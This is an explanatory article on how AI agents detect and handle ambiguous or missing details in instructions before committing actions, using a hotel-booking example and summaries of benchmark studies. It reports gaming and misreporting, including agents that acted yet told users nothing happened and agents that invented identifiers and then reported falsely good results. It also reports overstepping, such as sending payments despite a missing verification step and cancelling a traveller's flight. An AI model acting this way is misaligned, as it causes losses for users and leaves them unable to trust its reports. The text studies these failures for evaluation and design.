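# When an AI Agent Must Ask Before Acting, and How It Discloses What It Assumed

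## What an instruction leaves open

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out tasks for someone, such as searching a mailbox, editing files, filling in forms or paying for things. People usually instruct agents in a sentence or two of ordinary language, which rarely contains everything the job needs. Human assistants face the same problem, and they handle it by knowing their employer, asking questions, and making guesses that they mostly mention afterwards. Designers have to build these habits into agents deliberately, and the design matters most just before an agent does something that is hard to undo.

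The invented example used throughout is a user's request to an agent that can open their email, their calendar and a travel site. The user types, "Book me a hotel in Cambridge for the conference." A colleague in the same office would probably know what to do, but the agent still has to settle which Cambridge (England or Massachusetts), which nights, the maximum price, whether the room should be refundable, which card to use, what type of bed, and how to set the checkbox that signs the guest up for marketing emails.

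### Tool calls, and the ones that commit

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a description and a schema, which lists the tool's parameters and marks the required ones. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The software runs the call and returns the result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes what follows as a loop in which, after each result, the model may call another tool, ask the user something, or finish.

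A tool call can be valid and still contain values the user never supplied. *Tool use with Claude*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a weather tool with one required parameter, a location. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the call contains San Francisco. If the user only asks "What's the weather?", the model might ask where, or it might guess. The sample guess in the documentation is New York, with Fahrenheit as the unit. Anthropic offers a strict setting that guarantees calls match the tool's schema, but it doesn't prevent such guesses, because "New York, NY" is a valid location whether the user supplied it or the model guessed it.

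An *open parameter* is a value that the action needs but the instruction does not settle, either because the instruction omits it or because it can be read in more than one way. Open parameters include more than the empty fields in a tool's schema. A booking tool might take a hotel, two dates and a card number, but have no field for the most the guest would pay. The price limit is still an open parameter, because it determines which hotels are acceptable.

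If an agent guesses wrong about the weather, the user only has to ask again, but a wrong guess about a hotel costs money because paying is a *committing action*, one that changes something outside the agent, such as sending, buying, deleting or sharing. Reading the calendar, comparing prices and drafting a message to the hotel are not committing actions, so the agent can assume any dates while it browses, provided it checks that assumption before paying.

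Software needs a way to tell the two kinds of action apart. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's developer attach labels indicating whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or merely additive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). An application might let a read-only tool run freely and show a confirmation dialog before a destructive one. An unlabelled tool is treated as the worst case on every label. The labels are hints, and a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the protocol requires applications to distrust labels unless they trust the source.

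"Destructive" also covers fewer actions than "committing". A developer could defend calling a hotel reservation additive because it deletes nothing, even though it spends money.

Sometimes an instruction leaves open which action to take. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes "finalize" among its ambiguous verbs. Finalizing an email can mean saving it or sending it, and only sending it commits anyone.

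### Ambiguous, underspecified, in conflict

The user's "Cambridge" is ambiguous because it fits two cities, and the user didn't specify the nights at all. Both leave a parameter open, but they tend to call for different questions. The agent can offer a short list of options for the city ("England or Massachusetts?"), but "which nights?" has no obvious list of answers.

The literature uses the word "underspecified" inconsistently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets ambiguity aside and calls a problem underspecified when the known facts leave more than one answer possible. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for both ambiguous and missing information, and applies each category to three sorts of information: the goal, the context and the constraints. In its file-counting task, the full version asks for a line count, the version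 with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing identifies the input file without specifying what to produce. From here on, an instruction is *ambiguous* if it has several readings and *underspecified* if a value is missing.

Of the three sorts, a missing constraint is probably the easiest to overlook, because the sentence seems complete without it. A user who says "Book me a hotel in Cambridge" may have a price limit in mind, but nothing in the wording suggests one.

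She and her colleagues also distinguish ambiguity, which they treat as a property of language, from underspecification, which depends on both the language and the available context. They use "underspecification" broadly, for any request that remains unclear given the text and context. The same sentence can therefore be underspecified for one agent and clear to another. If the calendar entry gives the venue as Cambridge, Massachusetts, the word "Cambridge" is still ambiguous, but the agent doesn't need to ask which Cambridge is meant.

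"Request $30 from Daniel" leaves nothing open, so an agent that sends Daniel $30 has made a mistake by picking the wrong tool, and it did not need to ask the user anything. An instruction to "handle" a payment request does leave a gap, because it could mean paying the request, rejecting it or just notifying the user.

Conflicting instructions pose a different problem from missing details. Suppose the employer who set up the agent caps hotels at £150 a night and the employee writes "anything under £250 is fine". The agent now has two limits, and which one applies depends on whose instruction takes precedence. OpenAI's Chain of Command sets out which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats underspecified instructions as a further issue within the same framework. OpenAI expects the model to fill in those details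 itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The hotel case may well have two principals, the employee who sleeps in the room and the employer who pays for it. Asking the user about a conflict may not help, because an employee cannot necessarily waive an employer's spending cap.

### Which gaps matter

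Any instruction leaves many things open. The hotel sentence does not specify the floor, the pillows or the side of the building, and an agent that asked about all of these would be useless. Designers need a way to identify the gaps that deserve attention.

*ADEPTS*, a design framework by researchers at Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), proposes as a principle that an agent should check with the user what is wanted, in what setting and within what limits, "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, this is too broad, because the choice of floor also alters the outcome. It works better to count an open parameter as *material* only when its possible values lead to outcomes that differ in ways the user would care about. Most people would care which Cambridge the agent chose, but few would care whether it chose the third floor or the fourth.

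The narrower test has its own problem, which is that the agent may not know what the user cares about. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, leaves this to the assistant's judgement. Under the Spec, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask the user questions "as appropriate". This focus on actions is useful because an agent may be very unsure about something that hardly affects what it is about to do, while an assumption it is fairly sure of would be ruinous if wrong.

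An agent does not have to ask about every material detail that an instruction leaves open. It might find the answer in a file, or a wrong guess might be easy to reverse, and every question takes up somebody's attention. Designers can formalize this tradeoff as the *value of a question*, which weighs the expected loss that knowing the answer would avoid against the burden of asking.

Some gaps appear only after the user has sent the instruction. D'Oro and colleagues rank agents by how well they resolve ambiguity. An agent in the middle of their scale recognises that "book a flight" lacks information. An agent one level up talks with the user until it knows the route, time, airline and ticket class. An agent at the top level raises questions as they come up during the work, for instance when the chosen airline's website is down. The marketing checkbox is this kind of gap, because neither the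 user nor the agent can tell it exists until the checkout page loads.

### Ask, look up, use a default, or do not act

An agent has four ways to deal with an open parameter.

When an instruction leaves a value open, an agent can ask for it or look it up in a calendar, a contract or a company handbook. It can also use a *default*, which is a value for cases where nobody has been asked. Or it can decline to act, either by stopping or by leaving out the part that depends on the unknown value.

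A default is a *policy default* if the user, the organisation or the developer fixed the value beforehand by a rule ("always the company card for work travel"). Otherwise, the default is the model's guess at the time. A model can easily slip from looking up a value to guessing it. If a registration email names the venue, the model can look up the city. Three earlier bookings with double beds are only evidence of a habit, so a model that books a fourth because of them is still using a default. D'Oro and colleagues describe personalization as this kind of inference, in which the model works out what the user intends without having to ask. This saves the user time, but it also means that the model infers more of the values.

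If the agent fills in an unstated detail, such as a double bed, without telling the human, it makes a *silent assumption*. If it reports the choice and, where possible, how to change it ("I booked a double; the hotel will switch it to a twin free of charge until Thursday"), it uses a *disclosed default*. The agent may choose the same value for the same reasons in both cases.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts responses in nearly the same way: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising that anything was unclear. The study's last category is about apparent awareness, whereas here an assumption counts as silent whenever the human wasn't told, even if the model noticed the gap and considered it at length. Disclosing an assumption after the work is done is also more useful for a report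 than for an action that is hard to undo. If the assumption stated at the top of a report is wrong, the reader can ask for another report, but a customer who finds "I assumed Massachusetts" under a non-refundable booking can do little about it.

An agent can ask a human for a *clarification* or an *approval*. A clarification is a question that settles what the human meant, before the agent acts on it. An approval is a yes or no to an action the agent has already specified. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, illustrates the difference with a shopping example. An agent told to return "the shirt I bought last week" finds several shirts, so it needs a clarification about which one to return. When it goes to buy the replacement, there is only one way to proceed, but the price has gone up, so it should get an approval. The paper also gives the agent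 a reason to go back to the user when the request has become impossible, as when the larger size is out of stock.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guide for developers who build on Claude. The agent pauses for the user when it needs permission to use a tool or when it has a clarifying question, which the user sees as multiple choice. The two overlap a little in practice, because the developer can also let the user edit an action before allowing it. For example, a user who corrects the dates in a permission dialog clarifies the request without being asked.

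Neither form can replace the other. A person who sees "Hotel in Cambridge, three nights, confirm?" may well say yes even if the agent has chosen the wrong Cambridge. Someone who answers "England" when asked which Cambridge has not agreed to £400 a night. (The legal scope of a yes is a separate problem.) A principal can also approve a range of actions beforehand, such as booking any refundable room under £180 a night on the company card. The agent need not ask before acting within this range, which is called a *delegation envelope*.

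### A first attempt at the hotel

With these terms in hand, one can make a provisional sorting of the seven open parameters.

| Open parameter | Kind of gap | Provisional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Which Cambridge | Ambiguous | Look it up in the calendar or the registration email; ask if neither settles it |
| Which nights | Missing | Look up the conference dates; ask about the nights before and after |
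| Price limit | Missing | Policy default if the employer has a cap; otherwise ask |
| Refundable or not | Missing | Default to refundable, and disclose it |
| Which card | Missing | Policy default if there is a rule; otherwise ask |
| Bed type | Missing | Default, and disclose it |
| Marketing emails | Missing | Do not consent |

Most of these rows are debatable. The first depends on the lookup finding the right registration, and a mailbox may hold last year's as well as this year's. "The conference" may also be ambiguous, and the first two rows both depend on it. If the agent asks which conference the user means, one answer could settle the city and most of the dates.

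The rows also depend on one another, so an agent that works through them one at a time will miss how one choice affects the others. If the room is refundable, a mistake about the city or the nights is cheap to fix, at least until the cancellation deadline, so an agent that settles on a refundable room first has less need to ask about the rest. If it takes the cheaper non-refundable rate, a mistake about the nights becomes expensive.

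Bed type is probably the safest default in the table for a person travelling alone, but it may be the most material item for two colleagues sharing a room, and the agent can't tell from the instruction how many people are coming. The amount is the same on either card, but using one of them spends the employer's money, and the employee may or may not have the authority to do that.

Even "do not consent" can require the agent to act. If the site has ticked the marketing box in advance, leaving it alone signs the user up, so the agent has to untick it. An agent that waits to book until every row is certain may find no rooms left, because hotels fill up in conference week.

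## How an agent finds the open parameters

The seven open parameters in the hotel example came from a person who already knew what booking a room involves. An agent has only the user's sentence and its tools, and it has to work out what is missing. *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (Naik, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines the two problems by imagining an oracle that knows everything up to the present, including all earlier conversations, and never gives a wrong answer. A question is incomplete if the oracle has no answer to it, and ambiguous if the oracle has more than one. No such oracle exists, so designers rely on rougher methods. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that a model can recognise an ambiguity and still not ask about it.

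### Checking the tool's fields

The method that needs the least compute compares a drafted tool call with the tool's schema and lists the errors. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives the whole procedure in about twenty lines. The program first confirms that the tool exists. It then rejects the call if an argument is not in the schema, if a required argument is missing, or if a value has the wrong type or is outside the permitted range. The check needs no language model, and it never rejects a well-formed call. Each missing required argument is an open parameter, which the program can identify exactly.

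Models often make up a missing value, and a call with a plausible value passes the check. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a test called NoisyToolBench in which users gave unclear instructions. When a required value was missing, models tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) measured this for a set of factory analytics tools that accepted any text as an identifier. Across 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. If a developer replaced free text with a fixed list of valid identifiers, the check would reject the invented ones but still accept a real identifier for the wrong machine.

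Iyer shows that this last problem can't be solved within the schema. When a model calls one tool with arguments that belong to another, and the arguments happen to fit, only the user's intention distinguishes the call from a correct one, and the schema doesn't record intentions. The same is true when a model books a hotel in the wrong Cambridge.

The check also passes a call that leaves optional fields blank, even when a missing value matters more than any of the required ones. If a constraint has no field at all, as with a price limit, the check can't detect that it is missing.

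Stricter schemas may even hide some gaps, because a model that has to produce a complete call may fill a field it would otherwise have left visibly empty. They do greatly improve the form of the calls. Iyer sent ten models prompts meant to provoke faulty calls. When the models wrote their calls as free text, 13% to 57% of the responses contained a fault, compared with 0% to 5% for the stronger models when the interface enforced the schema.

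One remedy is to have a second model read the instruction alongside the call. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses a model as a judge for cases with missing required parameters. The judge accepts a question to the user, a reasonable default, a correct inference from context, or an explanation of what is missing. It marks down invented values and unexplained assumptions about critical parameters. This method covers more than a schema check, but the judge can also be wrong about which defaults are reasonable.

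### Comparing several attempts

If an instruction leaves something open, an agent may carry it out differently from one run to the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested this by giving agents the same tasks with and without clarified instructions. Across the models in the study, more tasks became reliable with clarification than became unreliable.

A detector can use the same effect in the other direction. It takes one instruction, runs the model on it several times, groups the results that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. A common measure is entropy:

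H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts in group i. If all ten attempts choose Cambridge, England, the entropy is zero. A split of seven to three gives 0.88 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two options. (The fall in entropy that an answer would bring can also serve as a reason to ask.)

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has the model write several answers and state the interpretation behind each one. A reader can then see where the answers differ, and so which parameter is open.

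Agreement between a model's samples is limited evidence that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this method on a robot planner in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They asked the model to choose among possible actions 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted how often it chose each. In some scenarios it never chose the right action, so the method gave that action a probability of zero. The method also took 20 times as long to run as the alternatives. An agent that sampled like this at every step of a thirty-step task would repeat that delay thirty times.

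The benefit is uneven too. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies in conversations with a simulated user, including Intent-Sim, which simulates the intents a user might have. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Intent-Sim scored 62.0%, slightly below the 63.5% that models reached with no strategy. On Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous database questions, it scored 68.5%, compared with 66.2% with no strategy. Neither set involves actions that commit the user, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the method would do on a booking.

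### Both methods on the hotel

Suppose the booking tool requires a hotel, two dates and a card, and has optional fields for the rate, the bed and marketing consent, but no field for a price limit. The agent drafts ten bookings from the user's sentence and the list of saved cards, without opening the calendar. The results below are invented, but typical of what one would expect.

| Open parameter | Schema check on one draft | Ten drafts compared |
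|---|---|---|
| Which Cambridge | Passes: the hotel exists | 7 England, 3 Massachusetts (0.88 bits) |
| Which nights | Error if blank; passes if the model made up dates | Six different pairs of dates |
| Price limit | No field to check | Prices vary, but no draft contains a limit |
| Refundable or not | Passes: optional | All 10 take the cheapest, non-refundable rate (0 bits) |
| Which card | Passes: the card is valid | All 10 use the first saved card (0 bits) |
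| Bed type | Passes: optional | 9 double, 1 twin (0.47 bits) |
| Marketing emails | Passes: optional | No draft mentions it |

Comparing drafts finds the city and the nights, which the schema check misses once the model has filled in the fields. But it ranks the bed above the card and the rate, although the bed probably matters least to someone travelling alone. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which can be low even for something the user would want to choose. To tell whether a parameter is material, the agent has to look at what each value would lead to, and neither method does that.

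The price limit falls in between. A person reading the ten drafts would notice the wide range of prices and realise that the user might have a limit. The program would only report that the drafts name different hotels.

The developer could make the rate, card and marketing fields required, with no preset value. This helps if the model leaves them blank, but if it fills them in anyway, the check works no better than before.

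### Asking the model how unsure it is

A third method is to have the model state its own confidence. A single number is hard to act on because an agent may be unsure for different reasons. Given the request "find me a shirt", it may be unsure which of hundreds of similar shirts to choose, or it may not know what colour the user wants. The agent needs to ask the user only in the second case. In the hotel case, the agent could be certain that its next click should open the search page and still not know which city to type.

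*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore splits the number in two. At each step, the model first rates its uncertainty about the request, u, and explains the rating. It then chooses an action and rates its confidence, c, that the action will help. A u of 0 means that the request is fully specified, 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. If u is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask. The order matters because the model rates the request before choosing an action that it might try to justify. The ratings stay in the history, so the model can use them in later steps.

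Matsnev chose this approach because it works with commercial models. Most companies do not let outsiders see a model's internal probabilities, sampling is slow, and training a separate detector requires labelled examples.

To test the method, Matsnev adapted two existing sets of tasks and made half of each underspecified. In WebShop-Clarification, an online shop, he removed details such as colour and material but kept the product type and price. In ALFWorld-Clarification, a simulated household, he removed either the object or the place, leaving instructions like "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an underspecified task received the full version and carried on. Five models each attempted 100 tasks per set with Matsnev's method and with two others that use a single confidence number. One discards the number after each step, and the other keeps it in the history.

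Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines precision (the share of tasks where the agent asked that were underspecified) with recall (the share of underspecified tasks where it asked). On the household tasks, the five models averaged 0.68 with two numbers, 0.50 with one remembered number and 0.39 with one forgotten number. Using two numbers therefore improved F1 by 36% over one remembered number and by 73% over one forgotten number. On the shopping tasks, the averages were lower, at 0.46, 0.21 and 0.18 respectively.

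These are clear gains over the other two methods, but the scores are less impressive. Because half the tasks are underspecified, an agent that always asked would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. The split method barely beats that in the household and falls well short of it in the shop. F1 does favor an agent that always asks, since it gives no credit for correctly not asking. GPT-5.1, for example, scored only 0.64 in the household, where 94% of the tasks it asked about were underspecified but it asked in fewer than half of the tasks that needed it. In the shop it asked in only about a tenth of the tasks that needed it, and its F1 was 0.15, while GLM-4.7 reached 0.76. Missing details may be harder to notice in the shop because a request for a shirt under a certain price sounds more complete than "put a mug somewhere".

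The threshold of 0.5 does not suit every model. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking and its F1 fell to 0.07, but DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A developer would have to tune the threshold for each model, and probably again after each update.

Asking for ratings may also make agents slightly worse at the task. The average success rate over five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% with the forgotten number to 27.8% with the remembered one and 27.0% with the split. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was clear and gave little thought to what to do. Each agent attempted each task only once, so differences of about a point are not strong evidence. However, GPT-5.1 dropped from 32% to 19% on a set of tasks on simulated websites. All the methods also left GPT-5.1 overconfident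 about its actions, so a stated confidence of 90% does not mean a 90% chance of success.

### Keeping a set of plausible actions

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that measures how misleading a model's confidence has been on past examples and sets a threshold accordingly. Ren and colleagues applied it to language-model planners for robots in a system called KnowNo.

A model might receive the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model first writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth choice, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as scores, written f(x, y) for option y in situation x.

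Before using the robot, the developers collect N example situations, called the calibration set, and label the right option yᵢ in each. They calculate how badly the model did on each one:

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

A κ near 0 means that the model gave the right option a high score. The developers choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, sort the κ values from smallest to largest, and take the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ as the threshold q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q:

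C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the threshold is the 341st smallest κ. Suppose this is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.9, it is the only option left and the robot goes ahead.

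If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its κ is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of being no larger than the threshold, the 341st value, and whenever that happens, the right option is in the set. The robot acts on that option if it is the only one, and the person picks it if there are several. The robot goes wrong only when the right option was left out, which happens at most 15% of the time.

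This guarantee holds even when the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the sets get larger and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E, yet still met the 85% target. The robot needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with a better model.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration examples, the person answers correctly, and the text given to the model lists the relevant objects. Because the robot's actions affect what it faces next, the steps of a longer task are not independent, so Ren and colleagues had to calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by its worst step. The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. In a real kitchen, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%.

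The guarantee holds only on average, which may be a bigger concern for agents that spend money or delete files. A system can meet an 85% target while failing most requests of one rare kind, and a ruinous mistake counts the same as a trivial one. Meeting the target can also require many questions. In a multi-step sorting task with a 75% target, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

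*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and two related methods on harder tasks. An average AmbiK task has about 23 objects and seven steps, while KnowNo's own tasks involve three or four objects and a single step. The dataset contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, and the two tasks in a pair can differ by as little as a word or two. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" in one task and "a mug" in the other, with two kinds of mug in the room. The robot should ask when the answer depends on personal preference, but not when common sense settles it.

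The methods mostly failed to tell the two versions apart. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked. With two Llama models it asked about half the time, whether or not the task was ambiguous, and one of the other methods asked almost every time with one of them. A much simpler approach, in which the model gives one action and labels it "certain" or "uncertain", usually came closer to the intended action. (This measures how well the action matched, so it does not show that the simple approach knew when to ask.)

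Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the models gave nearly all the probability to their first choice. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold is supposed to adjust for it. Perhaps the models often failed to list the right action. AmbiK also scores success differently, by matching keywords. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on its original tasks, they got results close to the published ones, which suggests that they implemented it properly. The models they used are now old, and newer ones might do better, though KnowNo in its original form can't run on a model whose probabilities aren't available.

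### Looking before asking

An agent can often find missing information by checking its environment before asking anyone. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested how well agents do this in 205 simulated phone scenarios where they could not ask the user anything. Each scenario has a simple request and a hidden requirement that the agent can discover by exploring the environment.

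In one example, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The connection tool needs only the device's identity, so a schema check would find nothing missing. But the phone plays different sound in each ear and its balance is set far to the right, so one listener would hear much less. An agent that reads the audio settings can switch to mono, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes.

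The language model Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone from a written description of what each action does. The agent received the request and a description of the apps and settings, but not the hidden rules. It had up to 50 steps. Another model then checked the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent had verified a backup before deleting a file.

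GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, and the weakest model in 4.9%. Many failures were partial, and GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Extra thinking time made little difference.

These rates do not measure how often agents fail in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so they deliberately left out the easy ones. The models also date from early 2026 or before. The pattern of mistakes is probably more informative than the scores. In 156 runs that met some criteria but not others, agents repeatedly acted on what they already knew without checking calendars, connected devices or settings. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed something without considering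 whether the change should be temporary.

Searching can also give an agent false confidence. In the factory system from *The Semantic Training Gap*, a user asked for quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched with an identifier it had made up, took the empty result to mean there were no failures, and reported that the station's quality was excellent. Similarly, an agent that searches a mailbox for the wrong conference name could conclude that the user has not registered. Before treating an empty result as an answer, the agent should confirm that the thing it searched for exists.

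### Gaps that appear midway

Some gaps don't exist, or can't be found, until the agent has started the task. "Pick up the cup" is clear until the robot enters a kitchen with three cups. AmbiK records the step of the plan at which each ambiguity begins. In the coffee task, the robot can run the machine before it matters which mug to use. *AgentAbstain* has office versions of the same problem. In one, the instruction calls for World Bank data but gives no year, and the database holds several. In another, the agent has to find an email about someone's birth details, but the sender's name is missing and several emails fit. *AgentAbstain* reports that Gemini 3 Flash forwarded one and saved a record without asking.

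Gaps can also appear while the agent works, such as when it reaches the marketing box at checkout or sees a message that the last refundable room has gone. Matsnev's method can detect these gaps because the model rates the request again at every step, and KnowNo builds a new set of options each time it acts. Repeating a schema check takes almost no compute. Comparing drafts takes more, so a designer might do it only just before payment, when the agent has a value for every parameter and can still change any of them.

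## How often agents assume silently, and why

An agent that has noticed an open parameter can still fill it in and carry on. Researchers can study this by testing agents on tasks with a known gap or by collecting complaints from users. The tests give a failure rate for those tasks only, and complaints show what goes wrong in practice but not how often. Neither method gives the share of everyday jobs in which an agent silently assumes something.

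### Pairs of tasks that differ in one change

*AgentAbstain* has the most useful design for this question. It tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as offices, banks and mailboxes. One version of each task is complete, and the agent should carry it out. The other has a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools, which means the agent should refuse or ask the user a question instead. For example, a hotel task might give the city and dates in the complete version but leave out the dates in the changed one.

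The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs where the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts scores 0% because it gets every changed version wrong. One that always refuses also scores 0%, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. Paired accuracy therefore does not reward asking about everything, unlike the F1 score in Matsnev's tests.

Two checks decide whether an agent held back. A program searches the log of tool calls for the committing action, such as sending an email, and a language model, GPT-5.4, reads the agent's final reply to see whether it refused or asked. If the task was to change something, the agent must pass both checks. It fails if it stops without saying that it refuses or asking a question, or if it takes the action and then voices doubts. About half the pairs call only for a report, and those are judged on the reply alone. GPT-5.4's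 labels matched the majority human label on 97.1% of the replies that people also labelled.

The researchers tested 17 models on four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model's loop and passes on its tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) were practically tied for the highest paired accuracy. The average was 45.7%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%.

The two leading models had different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the complete versions and held back on 65.4% of the changed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% of the complete versions and held back on 79.0% of the changed ones, making it the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

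Two of the study's eight kinds of change involve open parameters. In the missing-parameter tasks, the instruction leaves out something essential, such as which patient is meant in a request to send "the patient's record" to an address. In the ambiguous-action tasks, the instruction has several readings, so "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The other six kinds concern different problems, such as a broken tool or two constraints that can't both be met.

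| Model | All pairs | Missing parameter | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 51.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 43.8% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 45.7% | 51% | 39% |

Each kind of change has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair moves a score by about three points and small differences between models mean little. The gap between the last two columns is harder to dismiss because it remains among pairs where the agent got the complete version right. On those pairs, the average model failed to hold back 37% of the time when a parameter was missing and 52% of the time when the action was ambiguous. Models probably treat an ambiguous instruction as complete because every slot is filled.

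These failures are not all silent assumptions. Suppose an agent archives the user's old mail and reports, "I took 'clean up' to mean archive; you can undo this here." That is a disclosed default, and for archiving it may be good behaviour. *AgentAbstain* would count it as a failure because the agent neither refused nor asked. The study's failure rate therefore measures how often agents go ahead when the researchers think they should not, and it is a rough upper limit on how often they assume silently in these tasks.

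The tasks are also artificial. Language models generated them, although three human annotators each judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each model tried each task once, and the margin of error on paired accuracy is about 5.5 points either way. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed between runs on 16% of the tasks where it should have held back. An agent that asks a sensible question once may therefore not ask it when given the same instruction again.

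The study did not test Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which are newer than the models it covered. They may not do better, since newer models in the study did not always hold back more reliably than older ones from the same family. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 points, respectively. GPT-5.5 held back less reliably than GPT-5 (61% against 70%), and DeepSeek V4 Pro less reliably than DeepSeek V3.2 (43% against 52%), though both were better than their predecessors at the complete tasks.

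### No more careful when the action commits

*AgentAbstain* found no sign that agents take more care before sending or deleting something than before writing a report. Agents correctly held back on 58.5% of the changed tasks that called for a committing action and on 61.8% of those that called only for a report. Judged by the reply alone, they refused or asked on 63.0% of the committing tasks and 62.0% of the report tasks, and seven of the 17 models refused or asked less often when the action would have changed something.

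This comparison is weaker than the one within pairs, because the reports and the committing actions were different tasks. Harder or less obvious gaps could have cancelled out some extra caution. But if agents were weighing consequences at all heavily, a difference should appear across 17 models, and the earlier sections gave reasons to expect a large one.

The two checks together also sort the changed tasks into four outcomes, covering all eight kinds of change.

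| Outcome | Committing action | Final reply | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back properly | Withheld | Refuses or asks | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | Withheld | Neither refuses nor asks | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Not withheld | Neither refuses nor asks | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed restraint | Not withheld | Refuses or asks | 2.6% |

When an agent holds back without saying so, the user loses only time, but doesn't know that the job is waiting on an answer. If the agent goes ahead instead, the user gets a confident result based on a guess or an overlooked problem. Most silent assumptions fall into this second category, though an agent that disclosed its guess would also be counted there.

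The rarest outcome is also the most misleading: the agent acts but tells the user that nothing happened. This occurred in 115 runs, about half of them by OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 did it in roughly one in ten of the runs where it should have withheld a committing action. In one task, seven models left the traveller without a flight because they cancelled it before pointing out, correctly, that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

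An agent can also mention a problem and then carry on. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and sent $500 anyway. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the payment failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

### Guessing on a desktop

Agents in the paired tests used well-defined sets of tools. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *JUST DO IT!?*, tested agents that operate a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard, where relevant files and settings may not be visible. They wrote 90 tasks to study what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Thirty of the tasks test this tendency with instructions that are ambiguous or leave something out.

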